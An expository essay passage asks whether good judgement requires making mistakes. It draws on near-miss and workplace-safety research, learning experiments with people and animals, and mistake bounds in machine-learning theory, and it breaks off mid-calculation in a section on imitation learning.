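Near misses seem to offer a way to learn about disasters, because they happen more often, usually do no harm, and have much the same causes. *Categorizing errors in high‐reliability organizations* describes how organisations in nuclear energy, aviation and defence treat them as early warnings. But people can easily count a near miss as a success, because nothing bad happened.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown University, found that many people judge a near miss much like a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Some read that the manager's mission had succeeded, some that it had failed, and some that it had escaped failure by chance. The lucky manager got about the same rating as the successful one, even though the luck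 had nothing to do with the quality of the decisions.

Dillon and Tinsley then gave participants data about the chance of failure, and gave some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read the extra paragraph were more likely to choose a risky course of action. They acted on a feeling that the situation was less dangerous, even though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

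Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of experts in risk analysis and natural disasters as well as the general public, and people who had escaped one hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate before a later one.

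Feeling safer after an escape is sometimes reasonable, but it is a mistake to treat an escape that depended on chance as a sign of strength. A house that has stood through five hurricanes may well be strong. But if a house survives a mudslide only because a tree happened to be in the way, its owner has learned nothing about how it will do in the next one.

Later work showed that people can take the opposite lesson from the same event. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were encouraged to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. They found this for several hazards, including hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls these two views "resilient" and "vulnerable" and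 says that information about the harm an event nearly did can lead people to the vulnerable view.

Dillon also believes that near misses mainly change how bad people expect the consequences to be, not how likely they think them. In the threshold formula, people would be lowering C and leaving p unchanged. That is a strange lesson to draw from a near miss, because a flood that stops at the end of the street gives no reason to expect less damage if another reaches the house.

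The American Industrial Hygiene Association, a body for workplace health and safety professionals, goes further than the evidence supports. Its *Interpreting near misses* describes the research as unequivocal in showing that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming. But many South Carolina residents evacuated before Hurricane Bertha missed the state in 1996, and a study that Dillon cites found that this false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

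A survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, found that those who had had a close call on a farm in the past year perceived more risk. Depending on the type of risk, between 78% and 91% of these 106 students were in the group with higher perceived risk. Among the 58 students who had experienced a severe injury, the figure was 98% for every type. The survey can't show that the close calls made students careful, because those who do more dangerous work will have more close calls and better reason to think farms dangerous. The results do fit the idea that visible harm leaves a more reliable impression than a narrow escape. People also differ in how they interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* measured this tendency in 298 people and found that it predicted their responses to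 a near-disaster.

The danger is greatest when people repeatedly escape harm. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* cites an earlier study of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents who had come through without substantial damage tended to expect limited damage from later threats too. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes how even serious breaches of recognised standards in hospitals can come to seem normal and persist for years. A nurse who skips a required check and harms nobody gets no unpleasant feedback, and after a hundred such shifts the rule may seem pointless.

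Some cases suggest that smaller failures do prepare people for larger ones. South Korea responded quickly to COVID-19, and Hertwig and Wulff note that many observers attribute this to the country's mishandled outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015. That outbreak had done visible harm and exposed faults, such as poor infection control, that would have made a larger epidemic worse. By contrast, South Koreans lived through 147 North Korean missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and mostly ignored new ones. The MERS outbreak is the best kind of example for premise 4, though it involves only one country, and the government learned from it as much as individuals did.

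### The accident triangle

A famous version of Premise 3 comes from workplace safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many of them concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the large ones at the top in proportion.

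Heinrich's ratio alone does not show that reducing small accidents prevents large ones. A factory might have 300 slips and cuts a year and a 1 in 50 chance each year of an explosion. If the managers fit handrails and hand out gloves, they may halve the slips and cuts, but the chance of an explosion stays at 1 in 50. Measures that reduce small accidents prevent large ones only to the extent that they remove causes of both. Critics have pointed out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check how he arrived at his numbers.

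Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) later tested the idea on better data, using injury records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years. They found that less serious injuries at a site helped to predict deaths there. This supports a weak version of the triangle, in which a badly run mine has more accidents of every severity. It does not establish a fixed ratio, and it leaves open whether preventing the minor injuries would have prevented the deaths.

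Linda Bellamy (2015) studied the causes of thousands of serious accidents at work in the Netherlands. She found that the ratio of fatal to non-fatal accidents varied with the hazard, but that less severe accidents could reveal the causes of more severe ones involving the same hazard. A worker who slips on a ladder and catches himself may therefore learn something about fatal falls from ladders, but he learns little about gas leaks. I expect the same in a kitchen, where a cook would learn more about oil fires from a small flare-up in a pan than from repeatedly burning his fingers.

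The oil company BP is an example of what happens when people ignore this distinction. In March 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured more than 170 people. Operators starting up a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and ignited. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, then examined safety at all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007.

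The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had tracked its personal-injury rates closely, and its managers took the improvement in them as a sign that process safety was acceptable too. According to the panel, this confidence was misplaced, because injury rates were a poor indicator of whether the company was maintaining its equipment or controlling its most dangerous operations.

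The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the liquid in the tower had also risen too high during most of the start-ups in the preceding years. Those start-ups were near misses with the same cause as the disaster, as premise 3 requires. But they had ended without an explosion, and the company did not investigate them as near misses. A shared cause helps people prepare for a large accident only if someone recognises it beforehand.

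### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth argued in *Educating Intuition* (2001) that the value of experience depends on where people get it. In what he called a kind learning environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback, and the situations they learn from resemble those in which they will use what they learned. Tennis players, for example, see at once where the ball lands. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing, late or misleading. Someone who chooses job applicants, for instance, never finds out how the rejected ones would have done.

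Hogarth's best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave many of them the disease. Because each new case confirmed his diagnosis, he took severe daily mistakes for successes, and more experience made him more confident and more dangerous.

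Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that people can acquire reliable intuitions if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and people get enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters and nurses can meet these conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast political events years ahead generally can't. People's confidence in their intuitions doesn't show whether the conditions have been met.

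By these standards, a living-room floor is a kind environment for an infant learning to balance. Rare disasters make an environment wicked, because most careless acts have no bad consequences and the few disasters come too late to learn from. Kahneman and Klein also noted that the same professional may have real expertise in some tasks and none in others. A cook finds out several times an evening whether the chips are crisp, so thirty years in a kitchen should make him an excellent judge of chips, but he may have had no feedback about fires in that time.

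Even when people get feedback, they have to decide whether an outcome came from what they did or from luck. Suppose a careless cook has a 1 in 100 chance of an accident each day and a careful cook has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The careless cook has a 37% chance of getting through 100 days without an accident and the careful cook has a 99% chance, so a clean record of that length is only 2.7 times as likely for the careful cook. An accident on any given day is 100 times as likely for the careless one. A cook who doesn't know which kind he is therefore learns far more from one accident than from 100 days without one, provided he doesn't dismiss the accident as bad luck.

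People are inclined to credit good results to skill and blame bad ones on luck. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, had people play a touchscreen game in which they hit cartoon moles. During some periods the feedback depended on how close they came to the centre of the mole, and during others it was random. After each hit, the players said which kind of period they thought they were in. They were significantly more likely to say that the feedback reflected their skill after a good result, and that it was random after a bad one. The chance of a good result was nearly the same in both kinds of period (56% and 50%), so a single result gave them very little reason to say either.

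Even after bad feedback, the 51 players in the main analysis identified the kind of period correctly more often than they would have by chance. But when the feedback depended on skill, they were less accurate after a bad result than after a good one, so they were most likely to miss their own responsibility when they had performed badly. No one was hurt in this task, and no one's reputation was at stake. A serious accident may make people examine themselves more honestly, or it may give them a stronger reason to avoid doing so.

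After negative feedback, the players' next hit landed closer to the centre than after positive feedback, even when they had just put the result down to chance. People can evidently correct their aim without admitting that it was off. The players could do this because another mole appeared within seconds and they could try again, which is seldom possible after a kitchen fire.

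## Can people learn good judgement without making the mistakes themselves?

Philosophers have long doubted that one person can simply hand good judgement to another. A famous argument for this is in Book VI of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC. Aristotle observes that young people can become excellent at geometry but don't seem to acquire practical wisdom, his term for the ability to deliberate well about how to act. He explains the difference roughly like this:

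1. Practical wisdom concerns particular cases as well as general truths.
2. People become familiar with particular cases through experience.
3. Experience takes a long time.
4. The young have not had that time, so they can't yet have practical wisdom.

Unlike practical judgement, geometry deals with abstractions, which a clever child can grasp without having seen much of the world. Aristotle's example of a practical question is whether some water is fit to drink. A person can go wrong by believing falsely that all heavy water is bad, or by failing to notice that this water is heavy. A book can correct the first error but helps much less with the second.

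Aristotle doesn't mention mistakes in this argument. Years of good decisions under a good teacher would make someone just as familiar with particular cases. In Book II, he gives a reason to avoid mistakes while learning. He says people become good builders by building well and bad ones by building badly, which is why they need teachers. He therefore supports the experience claim (that judgement requires having dealt with many cases) but gives no support for the mistakes claim (that the experience must include mistakes).

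### Emotional involvement

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, come closer to defending the claim that people have to make the mistakes themselves. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they describe five stages between novice and expert. A novice follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. At the third stage, competence, people notice more features of a situation than they can handle, and have to choose a plan without a rule to guide them. Because the choice was theirs, they feel responsible for how it turns out. The Dreyfuses argue that joy at success strengthens the responses that worked and distress at failure weakens the others, until the person can see what to do without working it out.

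According to the Dreyfuses' theory, someone who reacts to each failure by looking for a better rule will never become an expert. They cite Patricia Benner's research on nurses, in which trainees stopped developing if they did not accept both the satisfaction of a job well done and the remorse of mistakes.

Rules plausibly can't cover every situation, and outcomes must then shape a person's responses. But it is doubtful that only strong feelings allow outcomes to do this. Nurses who are struggling may become detached because they have stopped improving, rather than the other way round. The children who learned to avoid a foam pit by falling into it showed little distress. Even if the Dreyfuses are right about feelings, a learner could be deeply involved in a long run of successes with very few failures, or in a close colleague's failures.

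### Being told what is right

Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, gives another reason why people can't get judgement just by listening to others. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), she imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but says she does not understand why it is wrong. To understand, Eleanor would have to be able to follow and give an explanation, draw the conclusion from the reasons herself, and do the same in a similar case with different details.

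Judgement depends on this last ability, because new cases always differ in their details. A cook who has been taught never to throw water on burning oil knows one rule. If he also understands that water sinks beneath the oil and turns to steam, he can work out that he shouldn't tip chips covered in ice into a hot fryer either.

Paulina Sliwa replies in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often do well to ask for moral advice, for example when a case is hard or when their own interests might bias them. Knowing when to ask is part of good judgement, and the 18-month-olds who followed their mothers' advice only at the borderline drop showed a simple form of this skill. David Enoch (2014) adds that if someone knows a friend's moral judgement is more reliable than their own, ignoring the friend puts other people at greater risk of being wronged.

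Both replies show that it can be right to rely on testimony, but not that a person who relies on it will do well when the adviser is absent, which is what Hills doubts. But her argument, like Aristotle's, doesn't require learners to make mistakes themselves. A teacher can supply the reasons that a bare verdict leaves out, then ask the learner to apply them to imaginary cases. Experiments can test whether people learn as well this way as from their own errors.

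### When errors help people remember

Janet Metcalfe, a psychologist at Columbia University, reviewed many such experiments in *Learning from Errors* (2017). Typically, some participants guess the answer to a question before they see it, while others study the question and answer together. Those who guess often remember the answer better later, even when their guess was wrong. But feedback is essential, because people who get no correction after a mistake on a test rarely give the right answer on a retest, as Metcalfe, Xu and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning from errors versus explicit instruction in preparation for a test*.

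People correct confident errors more often than hesitant ones, which psychologists call the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that surprise makes people pay close attention, as when someone who was sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia learns that it is Canberra. Another is that people tend to be confident about subjects they know well, where a correct answer is easier to fit in. Under either explanation, how well people learn from an error varies with how confident they were, not with how much harm the error could do. The effect therefore doesn't support the idea that people become careful in proportion to harm.

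In *Learning from one's own errors and those of others*, Metcalfe and Xu (2017) tested whether people have to make errors themselves to learn from them. In three experiments, students joined video calls in groups of three and heard 90 general-knowledge questions. For 60 of them, one student had to answer while the other two listened, and then everyone heard the correct answer. For the other 30, the experimenter just read out the question and answer. The students took a test on all the questions five minutes later, or a week later in the second experiment.

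In all three experiments, students remembered more of the answers to questions they had tried to answer themselves. They also did better after their own errors than after someone else's, by 0.55 standard deviations in the second experiment and 0.65 in the third, which psychologists regard as medium-sized differences. Hearing another student answer was never better than hearing just the question and the correct answer, and in one condition of the first experiment it was worse.

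This supports the first-hand claim, that the mistakes must be one's own, less strongly than it first appears. Students also did better on questions they had answered correctly themselves than on those another student had answered correctly, though they presumably knew many of those answers already. In the second and third experiments, they did no better on questions they had given no answer to than on those they had heard someone else fail to answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from committing to an answer and having someone check it, and being wrong may not add anything.

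Metcalfe and colleagues later compared learning from errors with ordinary teaching among 175 eighth graders at a New York City public school who were preparing for a state algebra exam. Each student was taught half of the material in eight after-school sessions. For the other half, the student took four short tests, each followed the next day by a lesson on the mistakes. Scores rose by 12.7 percentage points on the half taught ordinarily and 10.6 on the half taught through errors, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

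The researchers stress that lessons on mistakes took half as much of the teachers' time and so produced more improvement per hour of teaching. That is useful for a school, but students spent the same number of sessions on each method. The results also varied greatly between teachers. Two teachers focused on students' most common errors, yet one got much more from each hour of the new method than from ordinary teaching and the other got about the same. The method worked best when teachers had students discuss why they had gone wrong, and less well when teachers moved quickly to the correct solution.

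Dwelling on an error can also do harm. In *Don't make the same mistake twice*, children who saw reminders of their past errors alongside the correct answers later corrected fewer of those errors than children who studied only the correct answers.

### Training that encourages errors

Remembering a fact, such as the capital of Australia, takes no judgement. Research on training for work is more relevant, because researchers sometimes test people on problems that nobody has shown them how to solve. In error management training, trainers give people only basic information about, say, a computer program, and then set them difficult tasks. The trainers repeat slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" and tell trainees to expect errors, but do not help when a trainee makes one.

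*Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, by Keith and Frese, combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants. On average, people given error management training did 0.44 standard deviations better than people given other kinds of training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the first group would do better than about 67% of those in the second.

The benefit depended heavily on the test. There was no reliable difference during training. Afterwards, the advantage was only 0.20 standard deviations on tasks similar to those in the training, but 0.80 on tasks that required trainees to find new solutions, enough for the average trainee to beat about 79% of the comparison group. This is the best experimental support for the idea that mistakes help people develop judgement, because trainees had learned no ready-made procedure for those tasks.

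The advantage of error management training over step-by-step instruction is weaker evidence for the value of making mistakes than it looks, because trainees who explore on their own also plan, try things and find out what works. Some studies compared error management training with plain exploration, in which people worked without guidance or encouragement to make errors. Both groups could make plenty of mistakes, and the advantage shrank to 0.19. The larger advantage over step-by-step instruction might come from working things out for oneself, with or without mistakes.

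In one study, people who learned electronic searching with close guidance did about 0.75 standard deviations better than those who had error management training. A novice who runs a poor search still gets a list of results, and may not be able to tell that anything is wrong with it. Keith and Frese expected error management training to work only on tasks that make errors obvious, but the evidence for this fell slightly short of statistical significance.

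Error management training also fits badly with two of the arguments for mistakes. The Dreyfuses think that people need to feel their failures, yet in an earlier study Keith and Frese found that this training teaches people to control their negative feelings about errors and to think about the causes. According to the argument about burnt fingers and oil fires, mistakes make people more careful. But these trainers told people that mistakes were welcome, and could say so truthfully because 21 of the 24 studies involved learning software or database searching, where clicking on the wrong menu harms nobody. The studies show that people can become more resourceful by making harmless errors, but not whether they also become more careful about harmful ones.

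Keith and Frese describe one study that did involve danger. Joung and colleagues (2006) gave trainee firefighters stories based on real incidents. One group read about officers in charge who made errors, such as underestimating the equipment and people needed, while the other read about officers who made none. The trainees then read new scenarios, and those who had read about errors spotted more of the problems in them.

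### Learning with hardly any errors

In 1963, the psychologist Herbert Terrace showed that an animal can learn to tell two things apart almost without error. He gave pigeons food for pecking a disc when it was lit red but not when it was lit green. A pigeon normally learns this by pecking the green disc many times without getting food. Terrace introduced the green light early in training, at first so dim and brief that the birds did not peck. He gradually made it brighter and longer until it matched the red light in everything but colour, and the birds still hardly ever pecked it. He concluded that errors are not necessary for learning this kind of discrimination.

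Making errors hinders some people's learning. In 1994, Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson found that patients with severe memory loss learned words better when the researchers prevented them from guessing. An error helps only learners who can connect it with the correction, and these patients could not remember that a guess had been wrong, so they tended to repeat it.

Learning without errors may make a learner less flexible. When Marsh and Johnson swapped which colour was correct in a 1968 experiment, pigeons that had learned without errors had great trouble adapting. A bird that has never pecked a green disc hasn't learned what happens when it does, so it has little reason to notice that green is now correct. Similarly, in human training, errors help most with new kinds of task, though a pigeon choosing between two colours is very different from a person exercising judgement.

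Experiments show that monkeys can also learn caution from others. Monkeys born in the wild generally fear snakes, while those raised in laboratories usually don't. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let laboratory-raised monkeys watch wild-born ones react to snakes. The observers quickly became afraid too, and were still afraid three months later, although no snake had bitten any of them. When the researchers edited videos so that a monkey seemed terrified of flowers, observers did not learn to fear them.

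These monkeys learned caution from another animal's warning, without making a mistake or even seeing one. But they seem to have been ready to learn this particular fear, and they also feared toy snakes. There is no sign that they learned to judge how much caution a given snake deserved.

### Surgeons' failures

Heart surgeons need judgement, and their mistakes can kill patients. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino studied 71 surgeons who performed more than 6,500 operations over ten years using a new, less invasive technique. They counted an operation as a failure if the patient died, and examined how a surgeon's results changed with their own past successes and failures and those of colleagues at the same hospital.

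Surgeons' own successes predicted improvement better than their own failures did. With colleagues the pattern reversed, and failures predicted improvement better than successes. KC and colleagues explain this by the way people assign blame. Surgeons may put a death among their own patients down to bad luck or to how ill the patient was, in which case there is nothing to learn. When a colleague's patient dies, they are readier to look for something the colleague did wrong, and then avoid it. (The players who credited skill for their good hits and blamed chance for their bad ones were doing the same thing.)

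The study also found that surgeons learned more from their own failures if they had a longer record of success, or if their colleagues had failed more often. A surgeon who has seen colleagues lose patients in a similar way may find it harder to blame luck. So a surgeon's own failures can still be useful, though the result shows that they teach less by themselves.

In a larger study, Sunkee Lee and Jisoo Park followed 307 Californian surgeons who performed heart bypass operations between 2003 and 2018. According to Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?*, surgeons' performance at first improved as patient deaths accumulated, but later declined. The decline began later for surgeons with elite training or specialist expertise. Lee and Park think that each failure gives a surgeon more to learn from but reduces the motivation to learn, and that the loss of motivation eventually outweighs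 the benefit.

Both studies measure failure by patient deaths, so they are hard to interpret as evidence about mistakes. Patients can die after a faultless operation or survive a serious error. If many deaths were not the surgeon's fault, surgeons were often right to blame circumstances, and we would not expect them to learn much from those deaths. The studies also did not assign failures to surgeons at random.

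### Why people ignore their own failures

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach found a similar difference in controlled experiments. *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants, who answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they were right or wrong. Because there were only two options, either response revealed the correct answer. Yet a later test showed that people had learned less from being told they were wrong. When they watched someone else answer, they learned as much from that person's failures as from that person's successes. The researchers concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their self-esteem.

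This seems to contradict Metcalfe's finding that wrong guesses help people learn. Keith, Frese and two colleagues resolved much of the conflict in 2022. They replicated the original result, but the effect disappeared when they either told people the correct answer explicitly, as Metcalfe's experiments do, or described the same payment as money lost for each wrong answer instead of money earned for each right one.

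People can therefore learn well from their errors if someone tells them the right answer. If they are told only that they were wrong, they have to work out the lesson themselves, and many don't bother, even when it takes a single step. The second result suggests that they try harder when an error feels costly. However, the experiments compared two ways of describing the same payment, so they don't show that people learn more as the cost rises.

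### The optimal rate of failure

In an essay on the optimal rate of failure, the philosopher Amanda Askell argues that people ought to fail sometimes, whether or not they learn from it, because someone who never fails may be too cautious. For example, a person who has never missed a train has probably spent a lot of time waiting on platforms.

The caution threshold, C/(1 + C), makes it possible to work out how often a person with good judgement should fail. Suppose that the opportunities a person meets are spread evenly between hopeless and certain. Those worth taking then have chances of success spread evenly between the threshold and 1. The average chance of failure is half the distance between them:

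½ × (1 − C/(1 + C)) = 1/(2(1 + C)).

If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the person should fail a quarter of the time. If the loss is 99 times the gain, they should fail once in 200 attempts, and if it is 9,999 times the gain, once in 20,000. The exact figures depend on the assumption about opportunities, but the right failure rate always falls as the loss grows relative to the gain.

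A clean record is therefore evidence of too much caution only when failure does little harm. Someone who took 20 risks of the first kind with perfect judgement would have about a 1 in 300 chance of never failing, so a clean record would suggest that they were turning down good opportunities. Someone who took 1,000 risks of the last kind with perfect judgement would have a 95% chance of never failing, so we should expect a clean record.

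The saying about judgement and mistakes may sound convincing partly because people with good judgement take worthwhile risks, and some of these turn out badly. Nearly everyone with good judgement can therefore look back on a list of mistakes, and they would have that list even if they had learned nothing from it.

### Which necessity claim survives

People can learn good judgement without making the mistakes themselves. Trainee firefighters learned to spot dangers from stories about other people's errors, and surgeons' results improved after their colleagues' failures. Making one's own errors is still a good way to learn, because it can improve memory and help with unfamiliar problems.

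The claim that learning requires mistakes is harder to settle. Terrace refuted it for simple discriminations, and Mineka's monkeys learned a fear without one. For human judgement, the decisive test would be to train someone for years without letting them make a mistake or hear of one, and nobody has done that. The surgeons learned from success, but they all worked in a profession that studies its failures closely. A teacher who prevents a learner's errors also has to know what those errors would be, and often knows because somebody once made them. That is a good reason to think a profession needs mistakes to discover its dangers, though theory can sometimes replace them, as when physics shows the danger of pouring water on burning oil. But it is no reason to think each new member also has to learn from mistakes, provided the profession passes on what it knows.

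The claim that good judgement requires experience still stands, partly because none of these studies seriously tests it. Everyone in them who learned to judge well had dealt with many particular cases. Day-old chicks and newborn goats refuse to step onto the glass of a visual cliff, so caution can exist without experience. But their caution is a fixed response to one kind of danger, and judgement is for cases that no fixed response covers. Aristotle's second premise may, however, be too strict. He thought people become familiar with particular cases by living through them, but the firefighters got some of that familiarity from reading.

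## Must a learning algorithm make mistakes?

Unlike with people, mathematicians can sometimes prove whether learning algorithms must make mistakes, because a theorem can cover every possible algorithm. But each theorem rests on assumptions, and the hard part is deciding which assumptions fit a real learner.

### The mistakes an opponent can force

The simplest case is a learner that answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each one whether it was right. In *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, Littlestone (1988) asked how many mistakes such a learner has to make if all the correct answers follow one rule from a list it has, but it doesn't know which one. For example, an apprentice cook might predict whether each pan of oil will spit, using a list of 1,024 possible rules about how hot the oil is, whether the food is wet and so on.

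The apprentice can do well by majority vote. He predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, then crosses out every rule that got the answer wrong. Whenever his own prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong with it, so each mistake at least halves the list. With N candidate rules, the number of mistakes M therefore satisfies

M ≤ log₂ N.

Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the apprentice makes at most 10 mistakes, however many pans he sees. With a million rules he would make at most 19. He needs only a binary signal, and the limit of 10 holds even if he crosses out rules only after mistakes.

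Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. An opponent who picks the questions and hasn't settled on a rule in advance can ask a question that the remaining rules answer differently, wait for the prediction and declare it wrong. This is fair as long as at least one rule fits all the answers so far. The number of mistakes the opponent can force, K, depends only on the set of rules, and Littlestone proved that the best algorithm makes exactly K mistakes in the worst case. If the 1,024 rules cover every possible pattern of answers to ten questions, K is 10, so no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than majority vote.

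For other sets of rules, K is much smaller. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 unlabelled bottles contains something explosive, and the learner has to say whether each bottle is dangerous. If it answers "safe" every time until it is wrong, it makes only one mistake, so K is 1. By this measure the problem is about as easy as learning can be, but the one mistake is to call the explosive bottle safe. The theorem limits only the number of mistakes, not how harmful they are, so an algorithm with the best possible mistake bound can still make a disastrous one.

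The theorem shows that no algorithm that answers every question can guarantee fewer than K mistakes. A learner may still make none if it guesses luckily or meets the questions in a helpful order. An algorithm also can't guarantee when its mistakes will happen, because the opponent can repeat a familiar question for years before asking a new one. A long record without mistakes may therefore mean only that the learner hasn't been asked anything new.

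### The price of trying things out

In Littlestone's setting the mistakes eventually stop. They can continue for ever when a learner must choose between uncertain options and finds out about an option only by taking it. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, give the example of a doctor who treats a long sequence of patients with treatments whose cure rates are unknown. Statisticians measure the cost of not knowing by regret, which in this case is the expected number of cures lost compared with giving everyone the best treatment. With two treatments, the regret after n patients is

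Rₙ = (difference in cure rates) × (expected number of patients who get the worse treatment).

Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of n. Their theorem covers every method that does reasonably well whatever the cure rates turn out to be, meaning that its regret always grows more slowly than any power of n. For large n, such a method must give the worse treatment to at least about (ln n)/I patients, where I measures how easily results distinguish the two treatments. If the worse treatment cures a proportion p of patients and the better one a proportion q,

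I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For cure rates of 50% and 60%, I is about 0.0204, so at least about 49 × ln n patients get the worse treatment. That is roughly 450 of the first 10,000 patients and 680 of the first million, which means 45 and 68 lost cures. (The formula is exact only in the limit, so these figures are approximate.)

The doctor can never entirely stop testing the treatment that looks worse, because it may just have been unlucky so far. If it is actually the better one, abandoning it for good would harm every later patient. The more patients there are to come, the more certain the doctor needs to be before giving up on it. But the testing needed grows more slowly than the number of patients, and each tenfold increase in n adds only about 113 patients who get the worse treatment.

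These are mistakes only by comparison with a doctor who already knew the cure rates. Someone who doesn't know them shows good judgement by sometimes giving the treatment that seems worse.

Information from elsewhere can limit these losses. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) considered a learner that knows the best average reward and the gap, Δ, between the two options, but not which option is which. Its regret can be kept below Δ + 16/Δ, but must be at least 1/Δ. With a gap of 0.1, the total is between 10 and about 160 lost cures. The upper figure is loose, since it exceeds the 68 above, but it doesn't rise as more patients arrive. A doctor who has read that one of the treatments cures 60% of patients can therefore limit the total number of lost cures, but still has to find out which treatment it is.

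### Answering "I don't know"

The learners described so far must answer every time. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that may instead say "I don't know", after which they observe the correct answer or a noisy version of it. Any answer they do give must be accurate to within a chosen margin, and the chance of even one failure in the whole run must stay below a chosen limit. The aim is to keep the number of "I don't know" responses small.

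If the observations contain no noise, the learner can avoid mistakes altogether by answering only when all the remaining candidate rules agree, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one rule, because rules that disagree can't all be right. With N rules, the learner declines to answer at most N − 1 times. For the apprentice's 1,024 rules, the learner may have to say "I don't know" up to 1,023 times to guarantee no mistakes, while majority vote can make up to 10 mistakes.

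Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular, the troublemaker, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight, without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who only memorised what each group did might have to say "I don't know" about all of them. An owner who instead ruled out pairs, starting from the 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, would have to say it at most 89 times. An owner who always guessed, going with the majority of the pairs not yet ruled out, would make at most six mistakes.

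For some sets of rules, a learner has to say "I don't know" far more often to avoid mistakes. Suppose something happens only when several conditions hold together, and the learner has to work out which of n possible conditions matter. A learner that is allowed to be wrong can do this with at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). With 40 possible conditions, that is at most 41 mistakes, compared with on the order of a million "I don't know"s.

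Allowing even one mistake makes a great difference. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, worked out the exchange rate. With 1,024 rules, their basic method is to follow the majority when fewer than 32 rules disagree with it and otherwise to say "I don't know". If the majority turns out to be wrong, fewer than 32 rules remain, and the learner can afford to be completely cautious from then on. If it declines, it eliminates at least 32 rules at once. A refined version needs about √(2N) "I don't know"s, which is 45 instead of 1,023. In general, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most

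(k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1))

"I don't know"s, or about 30 for two mistakes and 22 for three.

They compare this to a puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with one egg has to start at the bottom and go up a floor at a time. With a second egg, they can skip floors and use the first breakage to narrow the search, so a building of 1,024 floors takes about 45 drops. This method works only when a breakage is acceptable, which it would not be with the explosive bottles.

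"I don't know" is useful only if somebody can supply the answer and the learner can tell when to ask. In the theory, the learner can tell when to ask because it has a complete list of possible rules and can check whether they agree. A language model has no such list, and *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudge their own competence in more than one in five cases, so they will sometimes answer when they should ask.

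A learner may stop improving if it makes no mistakes it can detect. Li and colleagues describe a program that must find the cheapest of three routes. It tries the middle route, which costs 13, and fits a formula to the data it has. The formula correctly predicts 13 for the middle route but predicts 14 for another route that costs 12. The program keeps taking the middle route, and every prediction it can check is right. If it had kept track of which costs it had established, it would have tried the cheaper route on its second journey.

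### Copying an expert

The most obvious way to learn without mistakes seems to be copying someone competent, which engineers call imitation learning. For example, a program can record what an expert driver sees and does, then learn to predict the driver's action in each situation. But a driver who always stays in the middle of the road never shows the program how to get back there from the edge.

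Suppose the program copies the expert wrongly with probability ε = 0.001 per step in situations like those in the recordings, and drives for T = 100 steps. Suppose also that every step off course costs 1, and that once the program goes off course it never gets back. A mistake on the first step then costs 100, one on the second costs 99, and so on down to 1 on the last step. The expected cost is about

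0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05.

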